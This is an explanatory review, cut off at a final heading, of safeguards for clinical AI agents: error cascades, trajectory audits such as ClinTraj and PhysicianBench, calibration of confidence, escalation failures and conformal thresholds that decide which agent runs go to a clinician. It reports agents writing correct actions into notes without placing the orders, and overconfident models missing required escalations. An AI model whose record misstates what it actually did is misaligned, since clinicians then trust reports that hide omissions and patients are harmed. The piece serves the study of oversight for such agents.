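# Safeguards for clinical AI agents: recalibration thresholds, tool-output validation, audit logs and clinician override

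## What a clinical agent does and how its errors accumulate

A clinical AI agent is a large language model (software that produces text) that works on a clinical task over several steps, calling other software and sometimes changing the patient's record. It might look up laboratory results, compare them with a hospital protocol, draft a prescription and book a follow-up test. Because each step depends on earlier ones, a mistake in one can harm the patient even when the agent's final summary reads well. Four kinds of safeguard address such mistakes: thresholds at which the agent stops or its operators must recalibrate it, checks on what other software returns and what the agent writes, audit logs of each step, and ways for clinicians to correct the agent or take over from it.

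### From risk score to agent

Hospitals used decision-support software long before agents existed. The simplest kind applies fixed rules, such as showing an alert when a patient's potassium falls below a limit. A risk calculator takes measurements and returns a number, such as the probability that a patient will deteriorate. A chatbot takes a question and returns text. In each case the software stops after producing its output, and a person decides what happens next.

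An agent keeps working after its first output. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes systems that plan a sequence of actions, carry it out through other software, look at the results and adjust. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for contacts. An earlier tool would produce a list, while an agent would also phone the clinics and check the user's calendar for a free slot.

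A clinical agent works in a loop. It reads the task and any information it already has, then forms a plan. Next it makes a tool call, which is one request to outside software, such as a laboratory system, a dose calculator or an order-entry system. The software returns a result, which is added to the text from which the model produces its next step. That step may be another tool call, a change of plan or an action such as filing an order. The loop repeats until the model treats the task as finished or a rule stops it. The model's only information about the patient is the text that people and tools supply, so a wrong tool result looks the same to it as a right one.

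Dinc and Ardic divide such a system into planning, action, reflection and memory. In reflection, the agent checks its own work, for instance for missing data or conflicting findings. Memory holds context during one encounter or across many. Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, used similar criteria to select studies for their review. A system had to plan, retain intermediate results, call outside tools and correct itself. They excluded software that only retrieves documents before answering.

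Much of the engineering in clinical agents is routine. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues improved an agent for MedAgentBench, a benchmark of clinical tasks in an electronic health record. They told the model to outline its plan before calling any tool and gave it a memory of earlier failures. They also added tools for arithmetic, formatting answers and querying the record. The query tool spared the agent from writing raw web requests, where it had been prone to syntax errors.

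How much the agent may do with its conclusions is a separate design choice. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) distinguishes assistance without independent decisions, cooperative work that a clinician reviews before anyone acts on it, and full autonomy with minimal oversight. In *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026) propose a finer scale for primary care, ranging from drafted patient messages to executable orders. A nurse with advanced training reviews the messages, but only a physician may authorise an order. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out that a highly capable agent still holds little delegated authority if a clinician must approve each action before it takes effect.

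### An invented case: low potassium

A hypothetical 71-year-old inpatient illustrates the steps. The patient has poor kidney function and a potassium level of 2.9 mmol/L, below the normal range of roughly 3.5 to 5.0. Too little or too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. Healthy kidneys remove a surplus, but this patient's do so slowly, so a potassium dose that would suit someone else could push the level too high.

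The hospital in this example lets its agent read results, draft drug orders for a physician to sign, and book blood tests without a signature. (Miura and colleagues' rules are stricter and would require authorisation for the blood test as well.) The agent works through five steps:

1. It queries the laboratory system for the latest potassium and kidney results.
2. It opens the hospital's potassium protocol and finds the branch for poor kidney function.
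3. It drafts a replacement order at the protocol's dose and sends it to the physician.
4. It schedules a repeat potassium test.
5. It writes a short note in the record.

Things can go wrong in at least four ways.

- The value is out of date. The 2.9 comes from a 6 a.m. sample. A doctor has since given potassium by drip, and the noon sample reads 4.1. If the query returns the morning result, the agent drafts more potassium for a patient who no longer needs it and cannot easily excrete it.
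- The value belongs to someone else. Two patients on the ward share a surname, and the query returns the wrong one's result. The agent then follows the protocol faithfully for a number that has nothing to do with this patient.
- The order goes in twice. The order system stores the draft, but its confirmation never reaches the agent, which treats the missing reply as a failure and sends the draft again. On a busy ward, two physicians sign one copy each.
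- Nobody owns the repeat test. The agent books it for 8 p.m., after the day team has left. The result shows that the potassium has overshot, and it arrives in the inbox of a doctor who has gone home. The agent's task closed when it made the booking.

The closing note could be identical in all four cases, recording low potassium, replacement drafted according to protocol and a repeat test booked. A reviewer who read only that note would have no reason to object.

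### Risks that build up across steps

To find these faults, a reviewer needs the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of the agent's tool calls, results, intermediate decisions and final output for one task or patient. Trajectory-level risks arise from how steps combine over time, so a reviewer who inspects only the final output can miss them. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, therefore argue that evaluation must widen from the performance of one model to the reliability of the integrated system.

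This distinction is central to Chow and Li's *From dialogue systems to autonomous agents* (2026), a conceptual review of the move from medical chatbots to agents embedded in hospital workflows. They argue that ethical risks come more from a system's interactions over time than from isolated outputs. In *MultiRetNet* (2026), Islam, Deo and colleagues present a neural network that grades diabetic eye disease from pairs of retinal images. The network is not an agent, since it keeps no memory and calls no tools, but they consider what would change if someone built an agent around it. They credit Chow and Li with identifying the risks of memory drift, error cascades across tool calls, diffused accountability, and misplaced trust over repeated use. Chow and Li's abstract covers the last three, but lists the spread of bias instead of memory drift.

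Memory drift occurs when the agent's stored information about a patient gradually stops matching the patient's condition. Suppose the agent recorded adequate kidney function on admission, and the kidneys then worsened over four days. If it relies on that note instead of the latest blood result, it picks the wrong branch of the potassium protocol. Copying the old note into each new one makes the error look better established.

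An error cascade starts with one bad input and continues through steps that are each correct given what came before. For example, if an agent uses another patient's potassium value, that value selects the protocol branch, the branch sets the dose, and the dose sets the time of the repeat test. A system's design affects where a cascade is likely to begin. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of agent designs, reports that systems in which one controller chooses among tools are prone to choosing the wrong tool, giving tools the wrong inputs and misreading their outputs. Compounding errors are the characteristic weakness of designs in which a lead agent directs several specialist agents. Xu and colleagues add that such errors can compound before any human intervenes.

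Accountability diffuses when a task is split among so many parties that no one is responsible for finishing it. In the case of the repeat test, the agent booked it, the laboratory ran it, the day physician had signed the drug order, and the night team never knew that a result was due. Each did their part, but no one was responsible for acting on the result, and the patient's potassium stayed too high.

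Misplaced trust develops over weeks of use. After fifty sound drafts, a physician may sign the fifty-first without opening the laboratory results. Miura and colleagues think fluent text makes this worse, because a draft that looks finished leads the clinician to check a plan rather than form one. Their paper is a commentary and does not measure the effect. A physician can also trust the agent too little, for example by rejecting ten good drafts after seeing one bad one.

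Islam and colleagues propose four responses to the risks they list: recalibration thresholds, tool-output validation, audit logging and explicit override pathways. A recalibration threshold sets in advance how far an agent's stated risks may depart from observed failure rates, or how much its patients and tools may change, before its operators must refit it or narrow its use. Tool-output validation checks that a result concerns the right patient and is current, complete and well-sourced before the agent relies on it. An audit log records, in order, what the agent read, did and was told. A clinician overrides the agent by rejecting, correcting or stopping what it proposes or does.

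Islam and colleagues do not pair the four safeguards with the four problems, and matching them in the order listed works only in part. Validation stops a cascade at its source, and a log helps with diffused accountability by recording who did what. But recalibrating a risk score will not correct memory drift, such as an outdated note about a patient's kidneys. Recalibration has more to do with misplaced trust, since a clinician can rely on a score sensibly only if it matches how often the agent fails. An override does little for a physician who trusts the agent too much to use it. In the potassium case, several safeguards address the same fault. A validation check could catch the mismatched patient identifier, the physician could reject the draft, and a pharmacist could later trace the wrong value through the log.

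### How small error rates add up

The more steps an agent takes, the more likely it is to make at least one error. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* steps succeed is 0.99ⁿ, so the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 18% for 20 steps. The table gives this probability for other combinations of success rate and number of steps.

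| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 99% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 95% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 92.3% |

To keep the chance of any error in a 20-step task to 1%, each step would need to be about 99.95% reliable, or roughly one error in 2,000 steps.

Errors in a real run often share a cause, so the steps are not independent. An agent that has opened the wrong chart will get the potassium, the kidney function and the medication list wrong together. With 20 steps and an average error rate of 1% per step, the average is 0.2 errors per run whether or not errors cluster, but clustering means fewer runs contain them. If all 20 steps always succeed or fail together, only 1% of runs contain an error, and every step in those runs is wrong. If no run ever contains more than one error, 20% of runs are affected. The 18% figure for independent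 steps is near the top of that range. An agent with fewer faulty runs is not necessarily safer, because those runs may be much worse.

Errors can also cascade, because a wrong output from one step can become an input to the next. If the 99% accuracy rate was measured with correct inputs and holds at every step, the formula still gives the chance of at least one error, since all inputs are correct until the first error occurs. After that, the 99% no longer applies. A dose calculation that is almost always right when given the patient's own potassium value will usually be wrong if the value came from someone else. A check by a second model is also weaker if it uses the same wrong value, because the model then has no basis for detecting the error.

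Many errors do no harm. An agent may look up an irrelevant result, misspell a word in a note or repeat a search without affecting the patient's care. Agents also repair some of their errors. Njei and colleagues describe ESCARGOT, a research agent that writes code to carry out its plans and debugs the code when it fails. They also describe MEDIC, a system for writing medication directions that uses fixed rules to halt a suggestion if its details conflict. Both methods need a detectable fault, such as the error message produced when code crashes. Retrieving another patient's potassium result can go unnoticed because the value is plausible and in the right units.

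Suppose, for illustration, that half of all errors are harmless and that the agent or a clinician repairs half of the rest. Each step then leaves a consequential error 0.25% of the time. The chance of at least one such error in 20 independent steps is about 5%, compared with 18% when every error is counted. A ward that ran such a task 40 times a day would still have about two affected runs daily.

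The arithmetic shows how risk grows with task length, but researchers have to run an agent on whole tasks to measure its actual error rate. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* cites PhysicianBench, a test of 100 long tasks in electronic health records, in which the best system succeeded at 46% of the tasks. This success rate does not measure safety, because an agent can fail a task without creating danger or take unsafe steps while completing one. Reviewers can count those unsafe steps only by reading the trajectory.

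### Agents in hospitals in 2026

Most agents in use do administrative work. In an evidence map published in July 2026, Xu and colleagues catalogued 29 agents, using examples from the United States in 2025. Many of these agents transcribe consultations, schedule appointments, answer billing questions or process prior authorisations, the approvals that American insurers require before they pay for some treatments. Cohere Health, which processes prior authorisations, reports handling more than 12 million requests a year and approving 90% automatically. Xu and colleagues caution that such vendor figures need independent audit.

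Their map also grades the evidence behind each agent. Twenty of the 29 have no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine are one grade higher, which covers early observation, laboratory tests and simulation. None has a prospective study of its clinical impact or a randomised trial with outcomes that matter to patients. Of the 43 studies Njei and colleagues found in a search up to December 2025, most took place in simulations or laboratories, and few measured clinical outcomes or safety.

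Commercial products mostly leave the decision with clinicians. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) places most of them on the lower two of four levels of autonomy, assistive and semi-autonomous. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* finds that no current system fully reaches the highest level it defines. AI systems have shown greater capabilities in simulation. In a randomised, blinded study with simulated visits, Google's medical system AMIE revised treatment plans over several appointments, and its overall reasoning about management was no worse than that of primary care physicians. This does not conflict with the PhysicianBench result, because the AMIE study tested judgement, while PhysicianBench tested the execution of work in a record system.

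Agents are already used in medicine despite limited evidence, and *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, a primer for clinicians, warns that they are changing practice through feedback effects that remain largely unstudied. According to *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, clinical agents are for now most convincing when they apply validated tools to narrow tasks under human oversight. The hypothetical potassium agent largely fits that description because it follows one protocol and a physician signs the drug order. However, it books the repeat test without anyone's signature.

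## How often a correct diagnosis hides unsafe decisions

Most evaluations of clinical AI score only the final diagnosis. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rated every decision in 300 cases. Depending on where the cases came from, 40% to 76% of the trajectories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

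### Replaying a patient's stay

The method, ClinTraj, replays old cases one stage at a time. Of the 300 cases, 96 are admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital. Another 96 are cardiology admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified American hospital records. The researchers limited these to patients who survived and never needed intensive care. The other 108 come from ASCENT, a public set of multi-specialty teaching cases that clinicians had divided into stages.

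Each case becomes a series of checkpoints. In the hospital records, the first checkpoint is admission. Each later day with new results adds another, placed before the clinicians acted on those results. At every checkpoint, the AI system receives the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, but never the clinicians' assessments or plans. It returns possible diagnoses, tests to order, treatment, and where the patient should go next (the disposition). At the last checkpoint, it gives a final diagnosis.

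For comparison, the researchers gave five models the complete results for the Chinese admissions at every checkpoint instead of holding back later evidence. The models reached an acceptable diagnosis about as often as before (77.8% of trajectories against 77.4%), but the share of trajectories with a clinically unacceptable intermediate decision rose from 55.3% to 88.7%, according to an automated judge. In about half of their intermediate decisions, the models explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist.

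### Scoring validity and potential harm

Every decision receives two scores. Clinical validity is 2 if the decision is acceptable, 1 if it is suboptimal but defensible, and 0 if it is unacceptable. Potential harm ranges from 0 (none) to 3 (severe, meaning a credible risk of death, permanent disability or irreversible organ injury). A harm score of 2 means moderate harm, such as avoidable deterioration or a clinically important delay in treatment. Raters split each decision into its diagnoses, tests, treatments and omissions, and the decision receives the lowest validity score and the highest harm score among these parts. Chen and colleagues call a decision potentially unsafe if its harm score is 2 or 3.

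The two scores can diverge. An unnecessary blood test may be impossible to justify yet almost harmless, while a reasonable treatment can still carry a moderate risk.

A language model that was not among the audited systems scored every decision. The researchers gave it the patient's documented diagnosis and a physician-written list of that disease's risks, but told it to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. It rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, while clinicians rated 23.5% so, and the researchers used clinicians' ratings of 300 complete trajectories to correct the model's rates. Three people from a pool of ten with clinical backgrounds scored each decision, and the researchers used the median score. A senior physician settled wide disagreements and disputes over critical treatment, discharge or emergency care.

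Trajectories that the model had flagged were more likely to enter this sample, so the researchers weighted each sampled trajectory by the number it represented. Suppose 400 trajectories have acceptable diagnoses, and the model flags 300 of them and clears the other 100. Clinicians read 60 of the flagged trajectories and find 36 unsafe, then read 10 of the cleared ones and find 1 unsafe. Each flagged trajectory in the sample represents 5, and each cleared one represents 10. The corrected estimate of the unsafe share is (36 × 5 + 1 × 10) / 400, or 47.5%, compared with 75% from the model's flags alone.

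The audit's main measure, abbreviated CUTR, is the share of trajectories with an acceptable final diagnosis that contain at least one potentially unsafe intermediate decision:

CUTR = Σ wⱼEⱼUⱼ / Σ wⱼEⱼ

Here *j* indexes the sampled trajectories and *wⱼ* is the weight. *Eⱼ* is 1 if the final diagnosis is acceptable and 0 otherwise, and *Uⱼ* is 1 if any intermediate decision is potentially unsafe and 0 otherwise. A second measure replaces *Uⱼ* with an indicator for any clinically unacceptable decision.

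### The results

The table shows both measures after correction, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Source | Checkpoints per case | Potentially unsafe decision | Unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 4.8 | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 24.8% (16.3–36.5) |
| MIMIC-IV | 5.8 | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 51.0% (34.9–66.9) |
| ASCENT | 2.7 | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) | 24.3% (18.5–32.0) |

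At the Chinese hospital, 78.6% of trajectories reached an acceptable diagnosis. About 43% of all trajectories reached an acceptable diagnosis but included a potentially unsafe decision along the way. Among trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis, 11.3% involved severe potential harm.

Differences between the sources partly reflect which systems ran on them. Data rules prevented the researchers from running two of the stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on MIMIC-IV, and they ran these models only on the Chinese admissions. For the three single models that ran on every source, the Chinese rate was 63.6%, closer to the MIMIC-IV figure. Longer cases also offer more chances for an unsafe decision, which helps explain the low rate on ASCENT. But length does not explain the whole finding, because 40.5% of the Chinese trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis already contained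 an unsafe decision within the first two intermediate checkpoints.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its trajectories at the Chinese hospital, and 35.2% of those contained a potentially unsafe decision. The 35.2% is a less direct estimate than the overall rates because the researchers did not sample by system. They grouped trajectories by the automated judge's labels and applied the clinicians' findings for each group to GPT-5.6 Sol's mix of groups. This assumes that trajectories with the same labels are equally safe whichever system produced them. The researchers checked for differences between types of system, but some groups were so small that the check could have missed a difference.

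Diagnostic accuracy was also a poor guide to which system was safer. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reached acceptable diagnoses more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its correct trajectories more often contained potentially unsafe decisions.

### How much the harm ratings can bear

These figures describe harm that could foreseeably follow if someone acted on the systems' output. No patient received care based on that output, and in a hospital, a physician might reject a bad plan or a nurse might notice a missing test. Chen and colleagues give no comparable rate for the clinicians who treated these patients, so the audit cannot show whether the systems were more or less safe than ordinary care.

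Raters considered many of the potentially unsafe decisions defensible. At the Chinese hospital, the gap between 55.2% and 24.8% means that at least 30% of trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis contained a potentially unsafe decision but no unacceptable one. The distinction matters most for the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the automated judge's uncorrected scores, 43.3% of its correct trajectories contained a potentially unsafe decision, but only 6.7% did when counting only harm from unacceptable elements. For the five single models together, the same change lowers the rate from 77.0% to 48.4%. The lower figures are the better measure of how often a system makes indefensible choices, because the higher ones also include choices that a reasonable clinician might make despite their risk.

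Clinicians also disagreed about harm. In a pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions, each of which the automated audit had identified as the first error in a trajectory. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.16 for whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm, 0.28 for whether there was an error at all, and 0.04 for whether the decision was unacceptable. Because these were all suspected errors, few were clearly safe, which tends to lower kappa. But agreement on harm was also weak in the main study, where a similar statistic was 0.23 for the full harm scale, compared with 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable.

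Taking the median of three ratings reduces the effect of one unusual rater, and 23.0% of decisions went to a senior physician. Seniors also reviewed a random tenth of the remaining decisions and moved only 2.0% of those across a safety threshold. This result is less reassuring because the seniors saw the three original ratings first.

Rating errors also accumulate, since one decision rated unsafe is enough to mark a whole trajectory as unsafe. If raters wrongly flagged 5% of safe decisions, independently of each other, they would flag about 19% of trajectories made up of four safe decisions. Hindsight may also inflate the rate, because the annotators knew the documented diagnosis, and an early symptom can look more alarming to someone who knows its cause. The true rate under a different panel could be well outside the published intervals, which account for sampling error but not for the choice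 of raters.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay cannot return the result of a test that nobody performed. If a system orders a scan that the original clinicians did not, it receives no images and may make a worse decision later without them. It also receives the results of tests that only the clinicians ordered, such as a blood test, and these may make its final diagnosis look better than its own investigations would have allowed.

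The patient's course is also fixed, whatever the system does. If a system stops a necessary drug, the patient in the record still receives it and improves. A mistaken idea can persist because the system's earlier decisions stay in its input, but ClinTraj misses cascades in which a bad action makes the patient sicker and the next decision harder.

Most of the audited systems were also single models, not agents in the sense used here. Five of the seven received evidence and wrote a decision. The other two were teams in which one model played three specialists who made proposals, a critic who looked for errors and a lead physician who decided. These teams did not search records or place orders either. On the uncorrected scores, 51.2% of the GPT-5.6 Sol team's correct trajectories at the Chinese hospital contained a potentially unsafe decision, compared with 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. On ASCENT,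 the rate was 44.4% for the Gemma team and 69.4% for Gemma alone. Each team ran on only half the cases, so neither comparison isolates the effect of using a team.

Errors in using tools would add to errors in clinical judgement. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to search a copy of the patient's record, place orders and write a note. Its 100 tasks come from written consultations between primary care physicians and specialists, and need an average of 27 tool calls each. After each task, scripts check the record for the right orders, and a language model grades much of the reasoning and writing.

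GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models, had the 46% single-attempt success rate mentioned earlier, but it completed only 28.0% of tasks on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 31.7% on single attempts. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 still led Liu and colleagues' public leaderboard with the same score. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the 12 models.

The scoring is strict because an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task, and tasks average 6.7 checkpoints. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 46% of such tasks. Many of the failed tasks may therefore have been nearly right.

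### Why omissions matter most

In the ClinTraj audit, the most common fault was omitting time-critical actions, which made up 42.0% of the failures that clinicians identified at the Chinese hospital. Premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis before ruling out serious alternatives, came next at 15.0%. For a patient whose chest pain might be a heart attack, an omission could be a missing heart tracing or blood test, and premature closure could be deciding that the pain is harmless. Unsafe decisions became slightly more common as the patient neared discharge, rising from 23.0% at admission to 29.0% at the last checkpoint before the final decision.

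Chen and colleagues tried not to inflate the count of omissions. Raters count a missing action only if it was due at that checkpoint or the system explicitly declined it, and they do not penalise the same omission again at each later stage.

PhysicianBench shows that a good note can conceal an omission. When the two best models failed to carry out an action, it was usually because they wrote the correct action in the note but never created the order. A physician who read the note could reasonably assume that the order had been placed. These two models rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, their reasoning was sound but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

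Omissions also account for most severe errors in written advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four medical search tools on 100 specialist consultations and variants of them. Three physicians rated how much harm each possible action would cause if wrongly taken or omitted. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors. A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested.

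Raters in this study agreed far more often than those in ClinTraj. For 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, all three scores fell within a three-point band on a nine-point scale. Their task was easier because they judged one listed action at a time instead of a whole decision. The 95.5% is also a raw percentage, which, unlike kappa, does not correct for chance agreement.

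The high share of omissions partly reflects how these studies score systems. Each compares a system's output with what experts expected to find, so a longer list of expectations produces more omissions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it, and that many of the missing items were counselling or follow-up. PhysicianBench and NOHARM both draw on Stanford patients and consultations, so they are less independent than two studies from different hospitals. Omissions were also the most common type of error in the Chinese admissions, a separate source, so the pattern is unlikely to come from Stanford's cases alone.

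Omissions are a particular problem for safeguards that inspect what an agent does. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* points out that a missing test or referral may create no event for such monitoring to detect. In the potassium example, software could check the dose in the agent's draft order. But if the agent never booked the repeat blood test, there would be no booking for software to check or a physician to reject. The audit log would show no error message, only a gap that a reader would notice if they already knew a test was due. To catch the omission in time, the hospital would need a separate rule that every potassium replacement requires a repeat test within a set number of hours, and an alert to a named clinician when that time passes without a result.

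## Setting the risk score at which a clinician must decide

Having a clinician review every run of a clinical agent would use up much of the time the agent saves. A hospital can instead give each run a risk score, let low-scoring runs proceed and send the rest to a clinician. The acceptance threshold is the highest score at which a run may proceed without a clinician's decision. To set it, the hospital needs a score that separates good runs from bad ones and a rule for choosing the cut-off.

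### Measuring calibration

A risk score is well calibrated if it matches how often failures occur, so that about 10% of runs scored 10% fail. Several measures test this, and a score can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs. Half have a risk score of 2% and half have 18%, so the scores predict 10 + 90 = 100 failures. 30 of the low-scoring runs and 70 of the high-scoring runs actually fail.

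- The observed-to-expected ratio divides actual failures by predicted failures. Here it is 100/100 = 1, the ideal value.
- The calibration intercept measures whether scores are too low or too high overall. It is the constant that someone would have to add to every score's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), to make the predicted total match the actual one. Here it is 0, also ideal.
- The calibration slope measures whether scores are too spread out. It is the *b* in the fitted line log-odds(failure) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(score), and its ideal value is 1. Here it is 0.39, because the real failure rates (6% and 14%) lie much closer together than the scores.
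- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts runs into groups by score, takes the gap between average score and failure rate in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. Both gaps here are 4 percentage points, so ECE is 0.04.

A hospital that checked only the ratio or the intercept would find nothing wrong, but if it let the low-scoring half proceed, it would get 30 failures instead of the expected 10. One poorly calibrated group can also go unnoticed in the ECE when many others are well calibrated, so *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports both ECE and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group.

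Calibration is different from ranking. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If every score were halved, the scores would no longer be calibrated, but their ranking would be the same. A hospital that also halved its threshold would accept the same runs.

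### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model how confident it is. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, then asked each model to rate its certainty in each answer from 0 to 100. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was the most accurate (91.1%) and had an ECE of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate (90.4%) but overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094.

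Calibration also varied by subject, with average ECE ranging from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Part of each figure is noise, because with 100 questions even a perfectly calibrated model would usually show an error of a few percentage points. Still, the same stated confidence probably carries more risk in some specialties than in others.

Every question in that study had a right answer among its options. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) took 500 questions from the same exam collection and replaced the right option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose the new option only 19.2% of the time, despite an ECE of 0.040 on the original questions. GPT-4o had a worse ECE on the originals (0.119) but chose the new option 38.2% of the time.

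Deleting the correct answer is an imperfect test of missing information, because the questions were still complete and a model that knew the answer had no option that fitted well. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69. About 77% of its wrong answers had a confidence of 0.8 or lower, so a cut-off at 0.8 would have stopped most of them. But it would probably also have stopped many correct answers to the original questions, where average confidence was only 0.81.

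Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, found these probabilities better calibrated than stated confidence in every model they tested. The difference was slight for GPT-4o, whose Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) was 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with stated confidence. Some developers do not release these probabilities, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5.

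Deciding when to hand over a case is harder than choosing an exam answer. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 400 synthetic episodes they had written, such as a call to a nurse about chest pain on exertion. In most episodes, information was missing, outdated, contradictory or late. The models had to choose whether to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate to a person.

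Even when prompted to look for such problems, the models missed 32% to 97% of the escalations required by the reference labels. Their average confidence was 0.83 to 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. It predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.77. Zheng and colleagues tuned a cut-off based on confidence alone, and it changed none of the models' decisions.

Adding simple rules that searched for contradictions, missing facts and warning symptoms reduced missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but led to unnecessary escalation of 7% to 17% of the other cases. The rules matched particular phrases, so in a stress test they caught all 30 trigger phrases but none of the paraphrases. A single author wrote the reference labels, and the models were far smaller than GPT-5, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial systems.

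### Scoring a whole run

The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a model can be well calibrated at each step and still give little information about whether the whole run will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding an agent for step-by-step confidence that matched the eventual outcome reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12. The tasks were not clinical, and the agent became better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

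*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) adds a risk score to an agent without changing the agent itself. CRC stands for conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses past cases to choose a threshold. The procedure first gives each step a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less trustworthy steps. A search's score might be 1 minus the search software's confidence in the result. A tool call might score high if the tool returned an error or its output conflicted with another tool's, and a final answer might score high if the evidence did not support it.

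The next step combines these into one score for the run:

S = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₜ)

Suppose the potassium agent's laboratory query scores 0.02, its choice of protocol branch 0.10 and its draft order 0.05. The run's score is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.162. If the step scores were accurate and independent probabilities of failure, 0.162 would be the chance that at least one step failed. The method does not require those conditions, because it uses the score only to rank runs.

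The product formula gives longer runs higher risk scores. Tasks in PhysicianBench averaged 27 tool calls, and a run of 27 steps that each scored 0.02 would have a combined score of 0.42. Opoku and Banahene also allow a weighted average, which does not grow with length but can hide a single risky step. If one of the 27 steps scored 0.90 and the rest 0.02, the plain average would be about 0.05, while the product formula would give 0.94.

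Neither version handles omissions well. If the agent never books the repeat potassium test, there is no score to include for that step. A designer would have to add a separate check, such as whether every potassium order has a repeat test, and count its result as a step.

### Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, the hospital needs past runs whose outcomes it knows. People, fixed checks or a separate model audit each step of these calibration runs and label it as failed or sound. One failed step is enough to label the whole run as failed. The hospital then chooses a limit, α, for the share of runs that proceed and turn out to be failures. A threshold qualifies if

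(1 + number of accepted runs that failed) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the number of calibration runs. The rule picks the largest threshold that qualifies. The added 1 is a safety margin that treats the next, unseen run as if it would proceed and fail.

With 199 calibration runs and a 5% limit, there can be at most 9 accepted failures, because (1 + 9)/200 = 5%. The table shows invented results for four thresholds.

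| Threshold | Runs accepted | Accepted runs that failed | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96 | 4 | 2.5% |
| 0.15 | 120 | 7 | 4.0% |
| 0.20 | 140 | 9 | 5.0% |
| 0.25 | 155 | 12 | 6.5% |

The rule gives a threshold of 0.20, so the potassium run, with a score of 0.162, proceeds. A hospital may also choose a threshold lower than the rule's. Opoku and Banahene suggest weighing the remaining risk against the burden of intervening, since a threshold that sends every case to a person is safe but useless.

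A strict limit needs many calibration runs. Even if no accepted run failed, the corrected risk would be 1/(*n* + 1), so no threshold can meet a 5% limit with fewer than 19 runs, or a 1% limit with fewer than 99.

The method guarantees that, on average, no more than 5% of future runs will both proceed and fail. This requires the calibration runs and the future run to be exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order from the same source. Because the method treats each run as one case, steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, and error cascades do not break the guarantee. The guarantee no longer strictly holds after drift, a change in patients, records, tools or models that makes the calibration runs unrepresentative. To handle drift, the full method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones and adds an alarm that can stop a run midway.

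### Failures that the final answer hides

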